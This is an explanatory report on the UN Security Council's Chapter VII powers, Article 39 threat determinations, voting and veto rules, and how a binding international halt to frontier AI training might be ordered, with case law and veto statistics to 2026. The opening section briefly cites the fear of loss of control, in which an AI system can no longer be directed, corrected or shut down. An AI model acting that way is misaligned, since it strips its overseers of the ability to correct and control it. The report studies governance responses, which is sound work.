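# The UN Security Council's power to declare a threat to the peace, its veto, and a halt to AI development

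## How a Security Council finding becomes binding law

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members and primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, lets the Council order every UN member state to act, including states that object. This power comes mainly from Chapter VII of the Charter (Articles 39 to 51), and the Council can use it only after finding that something threatens the peace or has already broken it. Any permanent member can veto that finding by voting against it.

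An international stop to AI development would need an order of this kind. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and an AI halt is an internationally ordered stop to training systems above an agreed threshold of capability or computing power. One reason to want a halt is the fear of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. States could also agree to a conditional AI treaty, which would require them to halt training once a stated warning sign of lost control appears. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Charter offers one general procedure for an order that reaches every state quickly.

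The process can be very quick. Article 28 requires each Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so that the Council can meet at any hour. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council demanded a withdrawal the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. The Council can act only when it has enough votes, as it did then.

### The finding

Under Article 39, the Council must first make a formal finding, called a determination, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A threat to the peace is the broadest of the three, and the Charter's drafters left it undefined.

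The Council itself decides whether the facts fit one of the categories in Article 39. In 1995 a defendant at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create the court that was trying him. The appeals judges' *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* described aggression as the more legal of the concepts and a threat to the peace as "more of a political concept". The judges held that the Council's discretion is very wide but must stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter. In *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, Mudhafar Al-Jbori (2026) wrote that if a threat is whatever the five permanent members can agree to call one, then Article 39 works less as a legal standard than as a voting outcome. That is about right in practice. The International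 Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has no general power to review Council decisions, so there may be nobody to enforce the legal limits on the Council's discretion.

A determination does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. The Tadić judges treated the finding and the response as separate choices. After finding a threat, the Council may issue orders or only make recommendations, as it could without Chapter VII. So the Council could declare uncontrolled AI a threat to the peace without making any training run unlawful. Such a resolution would make later orders easier to justify, but the Council would have to vote on those orders separately.

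### The orders that may follow

Article 40 covers provisional measures, temporary steps to keep a situation from getting worse while the Council considers what to do. *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a United Nations guide to the Council's practice, lists the usual measures as ceasefires, troop withdrawals and access for humanitarian aid.

Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, above all sanctions. These measures "may include" cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations, so the list is not exhaustive. The Council has gone well beyond it by imposing travel bans and financial restrictions on individuals, setting up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and creating a fund to compensate the victims of an invasion. An order to stop training AI models could therefore fall under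 Article 41 even though it is not listed. An embargo on advanced chips would fit the text more closely, because it would interrupt trade.

Article 42 allows the Council to use force when it considers that measures under Article 41 have failed or would fail, so it need not try sanctions first. The Council has no army of its own. Under Article 43, states were to make agreements placing troops at its disposal, but none ever did, and in practice the Council authorises peacekeepers, coalitions or regional organisations to act.

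The Council does not have to follow the articles in numerical order. The delegates who drafted the Charter at San Francisco in 1945 accepted Article 40 on the understanding that the Council could go straight to enforcement if it had to.

### Why states must comply

Binding Council decisions get their force from Article 25, in which UN members agree to accept and carry them out. The leading authority on the article's reach is the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, on the consequences of Council resolutions that declared South Africa's continued presence in Namibia illegal. The Court held that Article 25 is not limited to enforcement under Chapter VII, and that a decision binds Council members that voted against it as well as states without a seat on the Council. A permanent member can block a resolution by voting against it, but if it abstains and the resolution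 passes, it must comply.

A resolution can contain both binding decisions and recommendations, which create no duty to comply. To tell them apart, the Court looked at the wording, the discussions that led to the text, the Charter articles that the Council had invoked and any other circumstance that might help. "Decides" usually marks a decision and "urges" a recommendation, while "calls upon" can mark either. Andras Vamos-Goldman, a former legal adviser to Canada's UN mission, told Jennifer Trahan of New York University that negotiators sometimes choose ambiguous language so that each side can read the same text its own way, and that sometimes nobody can tell afterwards what the Council meant. *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly in Responding* (Trahan, 2023) describes a 2022 draft on Ukraine whose legal basis is still disputed for this reason. If a resolution to halt AI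 development used such language, any government that wanted to keep training AI systems could argue that the halt was only a recommendation.

A government might also object that a Council decision conflicts with its duties under another treaty. Under Article 103 of the United Nations Charter, duties under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement. In 1992, Libya relied on the Montreal Convention, an aviation-safety treaty, to resist American and British demands that it surrender two suspects in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, and it asked the International Court of Justice for interim protection. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply. The Court then refused Libya's request because the duty to obey the resolution appeared to prevail over the convention. By the same logic, no government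 could use a trade or investment treaty to justify defying a binding AI halt.

Sovereignty is the other likely objection. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and a company training a model in a data centre at home looks like such a matter. But the same paragraph makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The exception does not cover recommendations, and a lawyer could argue that a provisional measure under Article 40 does not count as "enforcement" either.

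All of these duties fall on states. AI companies are not members of the UN, so each government would have to write a halt into its own law and enforce it against its own developers.

### Nine votes and no veto

Under Article 27(3), a draft resolution on a non-procedural matter passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote yes and no permanent member votes no. Determinations are non-procedural, and so are orders under Articles 40, 41 and 42.

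A draft resolution ordering a halt to AI development would need yes votes from at least nine of the Council's fifteen members, with no permanent member voting against it. If fourteen members voted yes and one permanent member voted no, the draft would fail. If the single no came from an elected member, the draft would pass and that member would have to obey it. Abstentions do not block a draft, so it could pass with nine yes votes even if all five permanent members abstained, and the order would still bind every UN member. A draft with only eight yes votes fails however the permanent members vote. For that reason, the UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015) counts a permanent member's no as a veto only where the draft had enough support to pass without it.

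Adopting a resolution with nine yes votes when a permanent member abstains is hard to reconcile with the Charter, which requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this means all five permanent members must vote yes. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) says the future permanent members gave that impression at the San Francisco conference. But the Council departed from the literal reading almost at once. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate, who disliked a draft resolution on Spain, pointed out that his negative vote would make its adoption impossible, and abstained. The Council treated the resolution as adopted.

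In the Namibia case, South Africa tried to reopen the question of whether an abstention counts as a veto, because two permanent members had abstained on the resolution that referred the case to the International Court of Justice. The Court answered that a permanent member can block a resolution only by voting no. In December 1973, resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference, passed with ten yes votes, none of them from a permanent member. Four permanent members abstained and China took no part. A permanent member with misgivings about an AI halt could therefore abstain, letting the order through without endorsing it.

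Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. The requirement does not cover Chapter VII, so a permanent member may vote on a determination about its own conduct and could veto an order to halt its own AI programmes. Trahan, citing the legal scholar Enrico Milano, traces this limit to a compromise between Britain, which wanted parties to a dispute to abstain, and the Soviet Union, which was reluctant to weaken the permanent members even in their own disputes.

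Moving a halt into Chapter VI would not avoid this. Chapter VI is for recommendations, and even there the duty to abstain has fallen out of use. The Court held in 1971 that the duty applies only once the Council has found that a dispute exists and that one of its members is a party. Members rarely press for such a finding. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) dates the last such abstention to June 1960, when Argentina did not take part in a vote on Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) records that no member invoked the duty at the March 2014 meeting where Russia vetoed a draft on Crimea, although the text fell within Chapter VI.

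### A temporary freeze under Article 40

Article 40 is the Chapter VII power whose wording most closely fits a pause in AI training. It lets the Council call on "the parties concerned" to take provisional measures to prevent "an aggravation of the situation", without prejudice to anyone's rights or claims. A government could stop training for six months under such a measure without conceding that its models were dangerous or agreeing never to resume.

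Resolution 1696, of July 2006, is a loose precedent for an AI halt. The International Atomic Energy Agency had required Iran to suspend nuclear work, and the Council cited Article 40 to make that suspension mandatory. The Council acted while governments were still arguing about what Iran's programme was for, and an AI halt would be ordered in roughly the same circumstances.

*The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a textbook chapter, reviews the Council's practice and concludes that such measures can be binding. In July 1948 the Council "ordered" a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40 and later reminded the parties of their obligations. In 1990 Council members regarded the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait as binding. There is still some doubt, because "call upon" is normally the language of a request, but it matters little in practice because the Council could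 issue the same order under Article 41.

The more serious dispute is whether the Council must make a determination before it uses Article 40. The text does not settle it. The drafters meant the determination to come first, and early practice followed them. In 1946 a Council sub-committee found that Franco's Spain was not an existing threat to the peace and concluded that the Council therefore had no jurisdiction to order measures under Article 40 or 42. But the Council demanded a ceasefire between India and Pakistan in 1965 without a determination, and demanded another in the Six Day War of 1967, when it spoke only of a "menacing situation". Resolution 1696 also did not use the terms of Article 39, referring instead to "proliferation risks".

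One can read the wartime cases as measures under Chapter VI, or as cases where the determination was implicit. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* mentions both readings and still concludes that the Council should make the finding first. The Iran case is harder to fit with that view, because the Council named Article 40 in the resolution itself.

If the Council demanded an AI halt under Article 40 without making the determination, a permanent member could still veto the demand, because such a demand is non-procedural. But skipping the determination might spare the Council an argument over the word "threat". A permanent member that could accept a pause, but did not want a precedent for treating a commercial technology as a threat to the peace, might abstain on a text modelled on resolution 1696 and veto one that made the finding. Article 40 measures, however,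 are temporary and address the parties to a particular situation. A halt with no end date, or one that applied to every state whether or not it trains large models, would belong under Article 41, for which the Charter requires a determination first.

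## What counts as a threat to the peace

At San Francisco in 1945, several delegations asked for definitions of the terms in Article 39, and the conference refused. Iran wanted states to know in advance what conduct could lead to sanctions or military action against them, so it proposed defining a threat to the peace as any threat to the territorial integrity or independence of a member state. Bolivia wanted a definition of an aggressor. Spijkers (2011), in *The United Nations and the Evolution of Global Values*, observes that both proposals made the Council's measures look like punishment for breaking a legal rule rather than the work of an international police force.

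The French rapporteur of the committee that handled enforcement, Joseph Paul-Boncour, set out its practical reasons for refusing in his report. No list of hostile acts could be complete, and the Council might take an unlisted act less seriously. Aggressors could adapt their conduct to fall outside the definition. A definition that triggered enforcement automatically might also force the Council to act too early. These reasons mostly concerned aggression, but the committee left the Council to decide what all three terms meant.

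A government can therefore threaten the peace without breaking any law. *Petulant and Contrary* (Paige, 2017), a doctoral thesis on how the permanent members use the term "threat to the peace", points out that the Council's job is to maintain international peace and security, not to enforce international law, though the two often overlap.

### Where a threat begins and ends

Aggression is the narrowest of the three terms. In 1974 the General Assembly defined it as the use of armed force by one state against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state, and gave examples such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. The Council can use this definition as guidance but does not have to follow it.

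According to Spijkers, the drafters meant "breach of the peace" to cover coercion and undue outside influence as well as aggression. In practice the Council has used the term only for open warfare: the attack on South Korea in 1950, the Falklands in 1982, the war between Iran and Iraq in 1987 and the invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

A threat to the peace need not involve any fighting, but it must be more serious than the disputes covered by Chapter VI, which are "likely to endanger" peace if they continue. The United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 explains that the Council may recommend a procedure or terms of settlement for these disputes, and should generally send legal ones to the International Court of Justice. The Council cannot impose sanctions under Chapter VI.

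The Council first argued about this boundary in 1946, over Franco's Spain. Poland asked for a finding under Article 39 and wanted every UN member to break off diplomatic relations. It pointed to Spain's help for the Axis powers during the war and to military activity near the French border. A sub-committee found no existing threat, only a "potential menace". According to Paige's account of the debate, the permanent members disagreed about what was missing. Britain thought the facts met the test of "likely to endanger" but not the much higher one of "threat". France said the difference lay in how grave the danger was, not how soon it would arrive, because a Council that waited for imminent danger would often act too late. The Soviet delegate objected that if Spain had to take military action before it counted as a threat, the Council would by then be dealing with aggression. The Polish draft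 lost by seven votes to four.

The French and Soviet delegates lost the vote, but they had the better reading of the Charter. Article 1 gives the UN the task of preventing threats as well as removing them, which makes little sense if a threat exists only when fighting is imminent. The Council's later findings mostly fit the delegates' view.

### From Palestine to Haiti

Paige cites seven resolutions between 1946 and 1986 that found a threat to the peace. By one estimate, there were 73 wars between states in those years. Some scholars blame the Cold War for paralysing the Council. Others reply that the veto was working as intended, because the drafters created it to stop the Council from acting when the great powers disagreed.

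In 1948 the Arab states rejected an extension of the truce with Israel, and fighting resumed. In resolution 54 the Council determined that "the situation in Palestine" was a threat to the peace, ordered a ceasefire, and warned that failure to comply would demonstrate a breach of the peace. Several armies were already at war, but the Council seems to have chosen the milder term to keep the stronger one in reserve, so the label reflected the response it wanted as well as the facts.

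**Rhodesia, 1966.** The white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence in November 1965 to avoid majority rule. In April 1966 the Council found that oil shipments bound for the colony had created a threat to the peace, a finding that Paige's list of seven leaves out. In December, in resolution 232, it determined that "the present situation in Southern Rhodesia" was a threat and imposed the first mandatory sanctions in UN history. Critics pointed out that Rhodesia had attacked nobody, and argued that any threat of force came from governments that wanted to bring the regime down. Because the Council called the *situation* a threat, it did not have to decide who was threatening whom. Britain, the colony's legal sovereign, had asked for the sanctions, which weakened any complaint about interference in domestic affairs.

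**South Africa, 1977.** In resolution 418, the Council determined that South Africa's *acquisition of arms and related material* was a threat to the peace, "having regard to" the government's policies and acts. The preamble mentioned violence against the black population, attacks on neighbouring states and the fear that South Africa was close to producing nuclear weapons. Writers often cite the resolution as a finding that apartheid itself threatened the peace. Paige lists it that way, and Al-Jbori describes South Africa's policies as the threat. A UN committee had recommended such a finding in 1964, but the Council never quite made it. Instead, it treated the build-up of a dangerous capability, in the hands of a particular government, as a threat in its own right, and an arms embargo followed naturally from that.

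In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Security Council held its first meeting of heads of state and government. Spijkers describes the mood as close to jubilant. President Bush called the Charter a living document, and Hungary's delegate revived the idea of a standing UN force. The Council declared in its closing statement that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security.

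This sentence appeared in a statement by the Council's president, not in a resolution, and it made no determination about any particular situation. It did not widen Article 39 by itself, though people quote it as if it had. The next sentence of the statement assigned these problems to the UN membership as a whole, working through the appropriate bodies, so a government that wanted to keep the Council out of economics or the environment could consistently agree to the statement. Later arguments over Ebola, Covid-19 and climate change were largely about how far the Council itself could act on such dangers.

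**Libya, 1992.** Two months after the summit, the Council adopted resolution 748 on the Lockerbie suspects. It identified the threat as Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by concrete actions, and in particular its failure to respond fully to the requests in an earlier resolution, 731, rather than the bombing itself, which was more than three years old. This technique is useful to the Council because it can first make a request without using Chapter VII, then treat refusal as evidence of a threat. It is also circular, since 731 was not binding, and a state could be sanctioned for refusing a request that it had no duty to meet when the Council made it.

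By December 1992 Somalia's central government had collapsed, and armed factions were blocking food aid during a famine. In resolution 794 the Council determined that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" caused by the conflict, made worse by the obstruction of aid, was a threat to international peace and security. It authorised an American-led force to make deliveries safe. The finding did not mention refugees or any danger to neighbouring countries. The German international lawyer Christian Tomuschat concluded that the Council could now take up complete lawlessness within one country even if it had no effect on other countries.

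**Haiti, 1994.** The army had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. In resolution 940 the Council determined that the situation continued to threaten peace and security in the region, and authorised a multinational force to remove the military leaders. The Council cited systematic violations of civil liberties, the plight of Haitian refugees and the expulsion of human rights monitors. Nobody expected Haiti to invade another country, but the refugees affected other countries, and Aristide, whom the UN still recognised as president, had asked for help.

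In both the Somalia and Haiti resolutions, the Council stressed the "unique character" of the situation to reassure governments that feared becoming the next case. Unlike a court, the Council does not have to treat similar cases alike, so each finding shows only what its members were willing to accept at the time. Even so, by 1994 diplomats no longer had to identify a military threat to call a situation a threat to the peace.

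Scholars disagreed about whether this was progress. According to Paige's survey of the literature, Inger Österdahl thought a wider reading let the Council adapt and intervene when people needed it, but agreement among the great powers also removed the main check on abuse. Martti Koskenniemi thought the new findings reflected the interests of the United States and its Western allies more than those of the UN as a whole. His criticism is hard to dismiss for 1992, when Russia rarely objected and China usually abstained. Such findings would be much harder to make if either country opposed them.

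### Three views of the Council's discretion

The jurist Hans Kelsen, who wrote an early and influential commentary on the Charter, *The Law of the United Nations* (1950), thought the Council had complete discretion to decide what threatened the peace. He thought enforcement under Chapter VII existed to maintain peace, which was not necessarily the same as upholding the law. Because the Charter also attaches no penalty to inaction, Kelsen's followers hold that the Council has at most a moral duty to act, according to *The Security Council's Non-Determination of a Threat to the Peace* (Đipalo, 2018).

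Kelsen's view predicts the Council's behaviour well. It explains why the Council could act on Haiti and leave worse crises alone without anyone being able to call the omission illegal. But it goes too far as a statement of law, because Article 24(2) requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. De la Serna Galván (2011), in *Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter (Threat to the Peace)*, adds that because the Charter is a treaty, the Council must follow the usual rules of treaty interpretation and read "threat to the peace" in good faith, according to its ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose.

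The appeals judges in Tadić took much the same view, but they did not have to decide where the limits lay. Yugoslavia was at war, and they observed that UN members had long accepted that an armed conflict inside one country could threaten the peace. The best-known authority for a legal limit therefore comes from a case that was well within it. A resolution would cross the line if it called a small country's tariffs a threat to the peace purely to help a permanent member's exporters, but the Council has never made a finding that absurd. The limit on its discretion is unlikely to matter much for anything plausibly dangerous.

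Đipalo defends a third position, that the Council has a legal duty under Article 39. She argues mainly from the text, which says the Council "shall determine" the existence of a threat. The Charter also uses "shall" when it forbids states to use force and requires the General Assembly to approve the budget. Where the drafters wanted to leave a choice, they wrote "may", as in Article 99, which allows the Secretary-General to bring matters to the Council. She also quotes the sponsoring governments' statement at the San Francisco conference, which refers to the permanent members assuming an "obligation to act".

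That statement supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. The great powers were explaining that they needed a veto because they could not be expected to take on an obligation to act as a result of a decision they disagreed with. Other delegations tried to write a firm duty into the Charter. Norway wanted the Council to have a duty as well as a right to respond to aggression with force. New Zealand proposed that all members collectively resist every act of aggression, and warned that case-by-case decisions would invite "evasion, appeasement, weaselling". A sub-committee rejected New Zealand's text because nobody had defined aggression. The Charter contains neither commitment.

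Đipalo herself concedes that a determination is the outcome of a vote, and that nobody can impose the outcome of a vote as an obligation. That leaves only a duty to take up the question and vote on it, which a permanent member can satisfy by vetoing the draft. Her example also gives her argument little support. She argues that the Council broke the law in 2014 by failing to find a threat in Iraq while the Islamic State group overran much of the country. But in August of that year the Council adopted resolution 2170 against the group under Chapter VII, although it did not frame the resolution as a finding about Iraq.

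Rwanda better illustrates why people want the Council to have a duty to find a threat to the peace. In 1994 the Secretary-General recommended a finding and a larger peacekeeping force. The Council ignored this advice for four weeks while mass killings continued, then changed its mind. Its failure was terrible, but it is difficult to show that it was illegal. The Charter's text and the Council's practice best fit the middle position, under which the Council may choose whether to make a finding but the Charter sets outer limits on what it may find.

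### What a court can do about it

No court has overturned a Security Council determination of a threat to the peace. The closest any court has come to reviewing one directly was in Tadić, and only because the defendant challenged the tribunal's own existence. The trial judges declined to examine the Council's decision. The appeals judges thought a court must be able to decide whether it has jurisdiction, even if that means examining the resolution that created it. They dismissed the idea that judges cannot decide "political questions" as a relic of very old arbitration treaties. The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the tribunal's remaining work, reproduces the passage in *Political questions as non-justiciable disputes*.

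Judge Haopei Li disagreed. In a separate ICTY opinion, he wrote that judges trained only in law knew too little about international politics to decide whether Yugoslavia had threatened the peace, and that reviewing the resolution was "imprudent and worthless". Two years later, a trial chamber of the Rwanda tribunal took a position closer to his. It accepted that the Council was subject to the Charter, but held that judges could not review its assessment of a threat because they had no objective way to weigh the social and political factors involved. International judges therefore agree that the Council has legal limits, but disagree about whether they are competent to enforce them.

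The International Court of Justice avoided the issue in the Lockerbie case. In April 1992 it refused Libya interim protection, assuming at that early stage that resolution 748 was valid and saying that it did not have to settle the resolution's legal effect definitively. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, and Đipalo relies on his remark that the Council's duty to respect the UN's purposes is "imperative". But in the same opinion Weeramantry wrote that the finding of a threat was entirely within the Council's discretion. He was concerned with what the Council could do to Libya's legal rights after making that finding.

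In 1998 the Court held that it had jurisdiction over Libya's claims, which Libya had filed before the Council adopted resolution 748. It left the effect of the resolutions for a full hearing, which never took place. The parties withdrew the case in 2003, after Libya had handed over the suspects and agreed to pay compensation.

Courts have been more willing to review the measures that follow a finding of a threat to the peace. In October 2001 a Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Kadi had no chance to see or answer the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had violated his rights to a hearing, to judicial review and to property. The court said it was reviewing only the EU's regulation, not the Council's resolution,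 and it acknowledged the Council's power to determine what and who threatens the peace. The EU relisted him with a short summary of reasons. In 2013 the court ruled against the EU again, holding that at least one of the reasons had to rest on a sufficiently solid factual basis.

Kadi shows that a person or company harmed by a Council measure, including an AI developer told to stop training, has a more realistic chance of winning by challenging the domestic or EU law that carried out the measure than by disputing that there was a threat to the peace. It could argue that the authorities gave no reasons, heard no defence or had no evidence. If it won, the government would still owe the UN a duty under Article 25 to carry out the measure, but would no longer have the legal means to do so.

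### How the permanent members use the term

Courts leave the finding to the Council, so the views of its permanent members matter more than any legal test. Paige studied those views through the members' public statements. Earlier scholars had mostly looked at resolutions, which are negotiated compromises and exist only where the Council agreed. Paige compares relying on resolutions to reading a court's orders without its judgment. She also wanted to include cases where the Council discussed a threat but did not find one.

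The Council held 7,091 meetings between 1946 and the end of 2013. Using the UN's own guide to Council practice, Paige identified 50 situations in which members had seriously debated whether a threat existed. The Council found a threat in 29 of them and did not in the other 21. From these she built 22 case studies covering 26 situations, and coded each permanent member's arguments. She treated an argument as a pattern if a member used it at least three times and in at least a quarter of the relevant cases.

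She found no consistent definition for the Council as a whole, but a fairly stable approach for each permanent member:

| Member | How it tends to approach a finding |
|---|---|
| United States | Supported a finding in 16 of the 22 case studies. Asks first how grave the situation is, then appeals to human rights, democracy and the enforcement of law. |
| United Kingdom | Treats the finding as a question of applying law to facts, once the situation is grave enough. |
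| France | The readiest to support a finding, and the hardest to predict from one case to the next. |
| Russia | Most often objects that the proposed response will not work. Also stresses the limits of the Council's mandate, and looks for an international side to the problem. |
| China | Opposed a finding in 11 of the 22 case studies, most often because it saw the matter as a state's internal affair. Wants to see a route to a peaceful solution. |

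Russia and China often object to the same things. Russia typically vetoes action it dislikes, while China usually abstains, as Paige explained in an interview published by Deakin University, *Deakin law expert unpacks UN declarations of threats to global peace*. In the cases she studied, China disliked the proposed findings on Iraq in 1991 and Libya in 1992 but let both through. On Syria, however, both countries cast vetoes. A later article, *The Bear and the Dragon*, argues that the two governments are less opportunistic than Western observers assume, and that their positions follow from pragmatism and a state-centred view of international law.

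Paige also examined cases in which UN officials or fact-finders recommended a course of action. She set aside apartheid and Rwanda, where the Council followed the advice only after a delay. In the remaining six cases, the Council followed the recommendation once, over Spain in 1946, when the advice was to make no finding. In the other five, which included the Iran hostage crisis and the Syrian civil war, it rejected or ignored advice to find a threat. Paige calls the permanent members' reaction "petulant and contrary", a phrase she uses in her title. Six cases are too few to show that a recommendation makes a finding less likely, and officials may well speak up mainly when the Council is already reluctant. But the cases give little reason to expect an expert warning to be enough for a finding.

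Paige's evidence does not fully support her larger conclusion that each permanent member has a working definition of a threat. She studied public justifications, which governments choose for their audience, and coded them herself. An argument could also count as a pattern even if it was absent from most of the cases. Most importantly, the members who rely on gravity never explain how grave a situation must be, so their definition cannot settle a new case. She does show that the members' arguments recur, so a government drafting a resolution can anticipate the objections. The study also leaves out Somalia and Rhodesia, two of the cases that stretched the term "threat to the peace" furthest. It omits Somalia because states outside the permanent five did most of the talking, and Rhodesia because Paige thought an earlier resolution had distorted the debate.

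### What a new kind of threat would have to show

No resolution sets out the elements of a threat to the peace, but the findings up to 1994 and the speeches that Paige coded suggest what the sponsors of an unfamiliar case would have to prove.

Supporters of a finding on AI development would need to show an effect across borders. Article 39 does not explicitly require this for a threat, and the Council made its Somalia finding without it. But Somalia had no functioning government to protest. In other internal crises, the Council looked for some consequence abroad, usually refugees. When Iraq attacked its own population in 1991, Turkey and Iran brought the matter to the Council because people were fleeing into their territory. Russia pointed to international effects in four of the cases where it supported a finding. Such effects are also the natural answer to an objection from China that the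 Council is meddling in a country's internal affairs.

Almost everyone considers gravity when deciding whether a situation threatens the peace. The United States relied on it in 10 of Paige's 22 case studies, sometimes to support a finding and sometimes to oppose one. It usually measured gravity by the violence already under way, but in the debates on weapons of mass destruction it was willing to count violence that might follow. That precedent is important for any danger that has not yet hurt anyone, though it concerned weapons whose effects everybody understood.

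The Council has found threats to the peace even when harm was not imminent. It did not wait for South Africa to use its new arms, and nobody suggested in 1992 that Libya was about to bomb another airliner. But it has looked for something that already exists, such as a weapons build-up, a refusal to cooperate or a blocked aid convoy, from which harm could reasonably follow. A forecast with no present facts behind it would look much more like the "potential menace" of 1946.

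An identifiable source may be the hardest element for a new kind of danger to meet. Most of the country-specific findings described here concerned a particular government or armed group that could change its behaviour. The source did not have to be guilty of anything, but it had to be specific enough for the Council to know where to send troops or whom to sanction. In Somalia, for example, the Council named a human tragedy as the threat. De la Serna Galván writes that the Council dealt only with specific situations until resolutions 1373 and 1540, on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, which imposed duties on every state.

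Sponsors would also need to propose a remedy that looked likely to work. The legal definition does not require this, but doubt about the proposed response was Russia's most common reason for opposing a finding, and China and the United States repeatedly made the same argument. Because the permanent members in practice judge the threat and the remedy together, a government can prove the danger and still lose the vote on the finding if its proposed response is unconvincing.

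## Findings made and findings vetoed

The Council rarely invoked Chapter VII for most of the Cold War. According to Stojkovski's *The UN Security Council Through The Numbers* (2025), the Council had invoked the chapter in 22 of the 646 resolutions it adopted by the end of 1989, or about 3%. From 1990 to the end of 2024, it invoked the chapter in 880 of 2,121 resolutions, or about 41%.

These figures count resolutions, not findings. The Council usually repeats a finding whenever it renews the sanctions or peacekeeping force that depends on it, so one long crisis can produce dozens of Chapter VII resolutions. The early figures, by contrast, are too low. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) points out that the Council relied on the chapter over Palestine in 1948 and Korea in 1950 without naming it, and first wrote "acting under Chapter VII" into a resolution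 in 1968. Even in 2001, Resolution 1376, on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, contained a finding but didn't mention the chapter. Careful counts could therefore differ, though hardly by enough to account for a fortyfold increase.

The Council used coercion even more rarely. *The UN Security Council in the 21st Century* (von Einsiedel, Malone and Stagno Ugarte, 2015) lists two authorisations of military action before 1990, for Korea in 1950 and the Congo in the early 1960s, and two sets of mandatory sanctions, on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. It leaves out a narrow authorisation from 1966, when the Council let Britain use force to stop oil reaching Rhodesia through Mozambique. Between 1991 and 2000 the Council imposed twelve sets of sanctions.

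The Council's output has been falling again since 2021. It adopted 57 resolutions that year and 44 in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Only 61% of the 2025 resolutions were unanimous, against 84% over the decade to 2023. The Council had adopted 18 resolutions in 2026 by 29 September, compared with 26 by the end of September 2025, based on the numbering in Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. It still uses Chapter VII regularly, and invoked it in 24 of its 46 resolutions in 2024. But much of this work maintains existing measures, and even that has become difficult. In September 2026 the Council extended its Sudan sanctions by only four weeks.

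### Who casts the vetoes

The permanent members cast 323 recorded vetoes between 1946 and the end of October 2026. The table starts from the totals in *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which run to 7 April, and adds the vetoes cast in September and October.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | On applications for UN membership | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (including the Soviet Union) | 158 | 51 | 44 |
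| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Russia's lead in vetoes comes partly from the early Cold War, when the Soviet Union kept vetoing new members because it feared a pro-Western majority in the General Assembly. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has cast more than any other country since then, most often to protect Israel. France and Britain last used theirs in December 1989, when they joined the United States in vetoing a resolution that criticized the American invasion of Panama.

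The 1990s had ten vetoed drafts, fewer than any other decade. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 36 vetoes in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 47 in the next ten years. The Syrian civil war explains a good part of the rise. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them with China. China has not cast a veto alone since February 1999, when it ended a UN mission meant to keep war from spreading to Macedonia. China said the country was now stable, but most observers thought the real reason was Macedonia's recognition of Taiwan a few weeks earlier.

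Permanent members cast four vetoes in 2025. The United States blocked two drafts on Gaza, one in June and one in September, that all 14 other members supported. In February, Russia vetoed two European amendments to an American draft on Ukraine, which the Council then adopted without them.

Permanent members cast five vetoes on three drafts in the first ten months of 2026. China and Russia both vetoed a draft on the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz in April and another on Iran in September. On 30 October Russia alone vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, which had 11 votes in favour, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026).

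### Similar facts, different outcomes

Pairs of cases with similar facts but different votes are more useful here than totals, which do not show what the members disagreed about.

North Korea provides the clearest pair of cases, since both involve the same country and weapons programme. North Korea first tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later all 15 Council members voted for resolution 1718, which found a "clear threat to international peace and security" and banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile materials and luxury goods. The resolution explicitly cited Article 41 so that nobody could later read it as permission to use force. Russia and China were among the governments that pressed for this precision.

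By 2022 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests, and in March of that year it launched an intercontinental missile. The United States proposed cutting the amount of oil the country could import. On 26 May, 13 members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it. China argued that more sanctions would only raise tension and hurt ordinary people, and Russia argued that sanctions had plainly failed to stop the programme. Both objected to the remedy, as Russia most often does in the debates Paige studied. Neither disputed that the programme was dangerous, and the 2006 finding remained in place.

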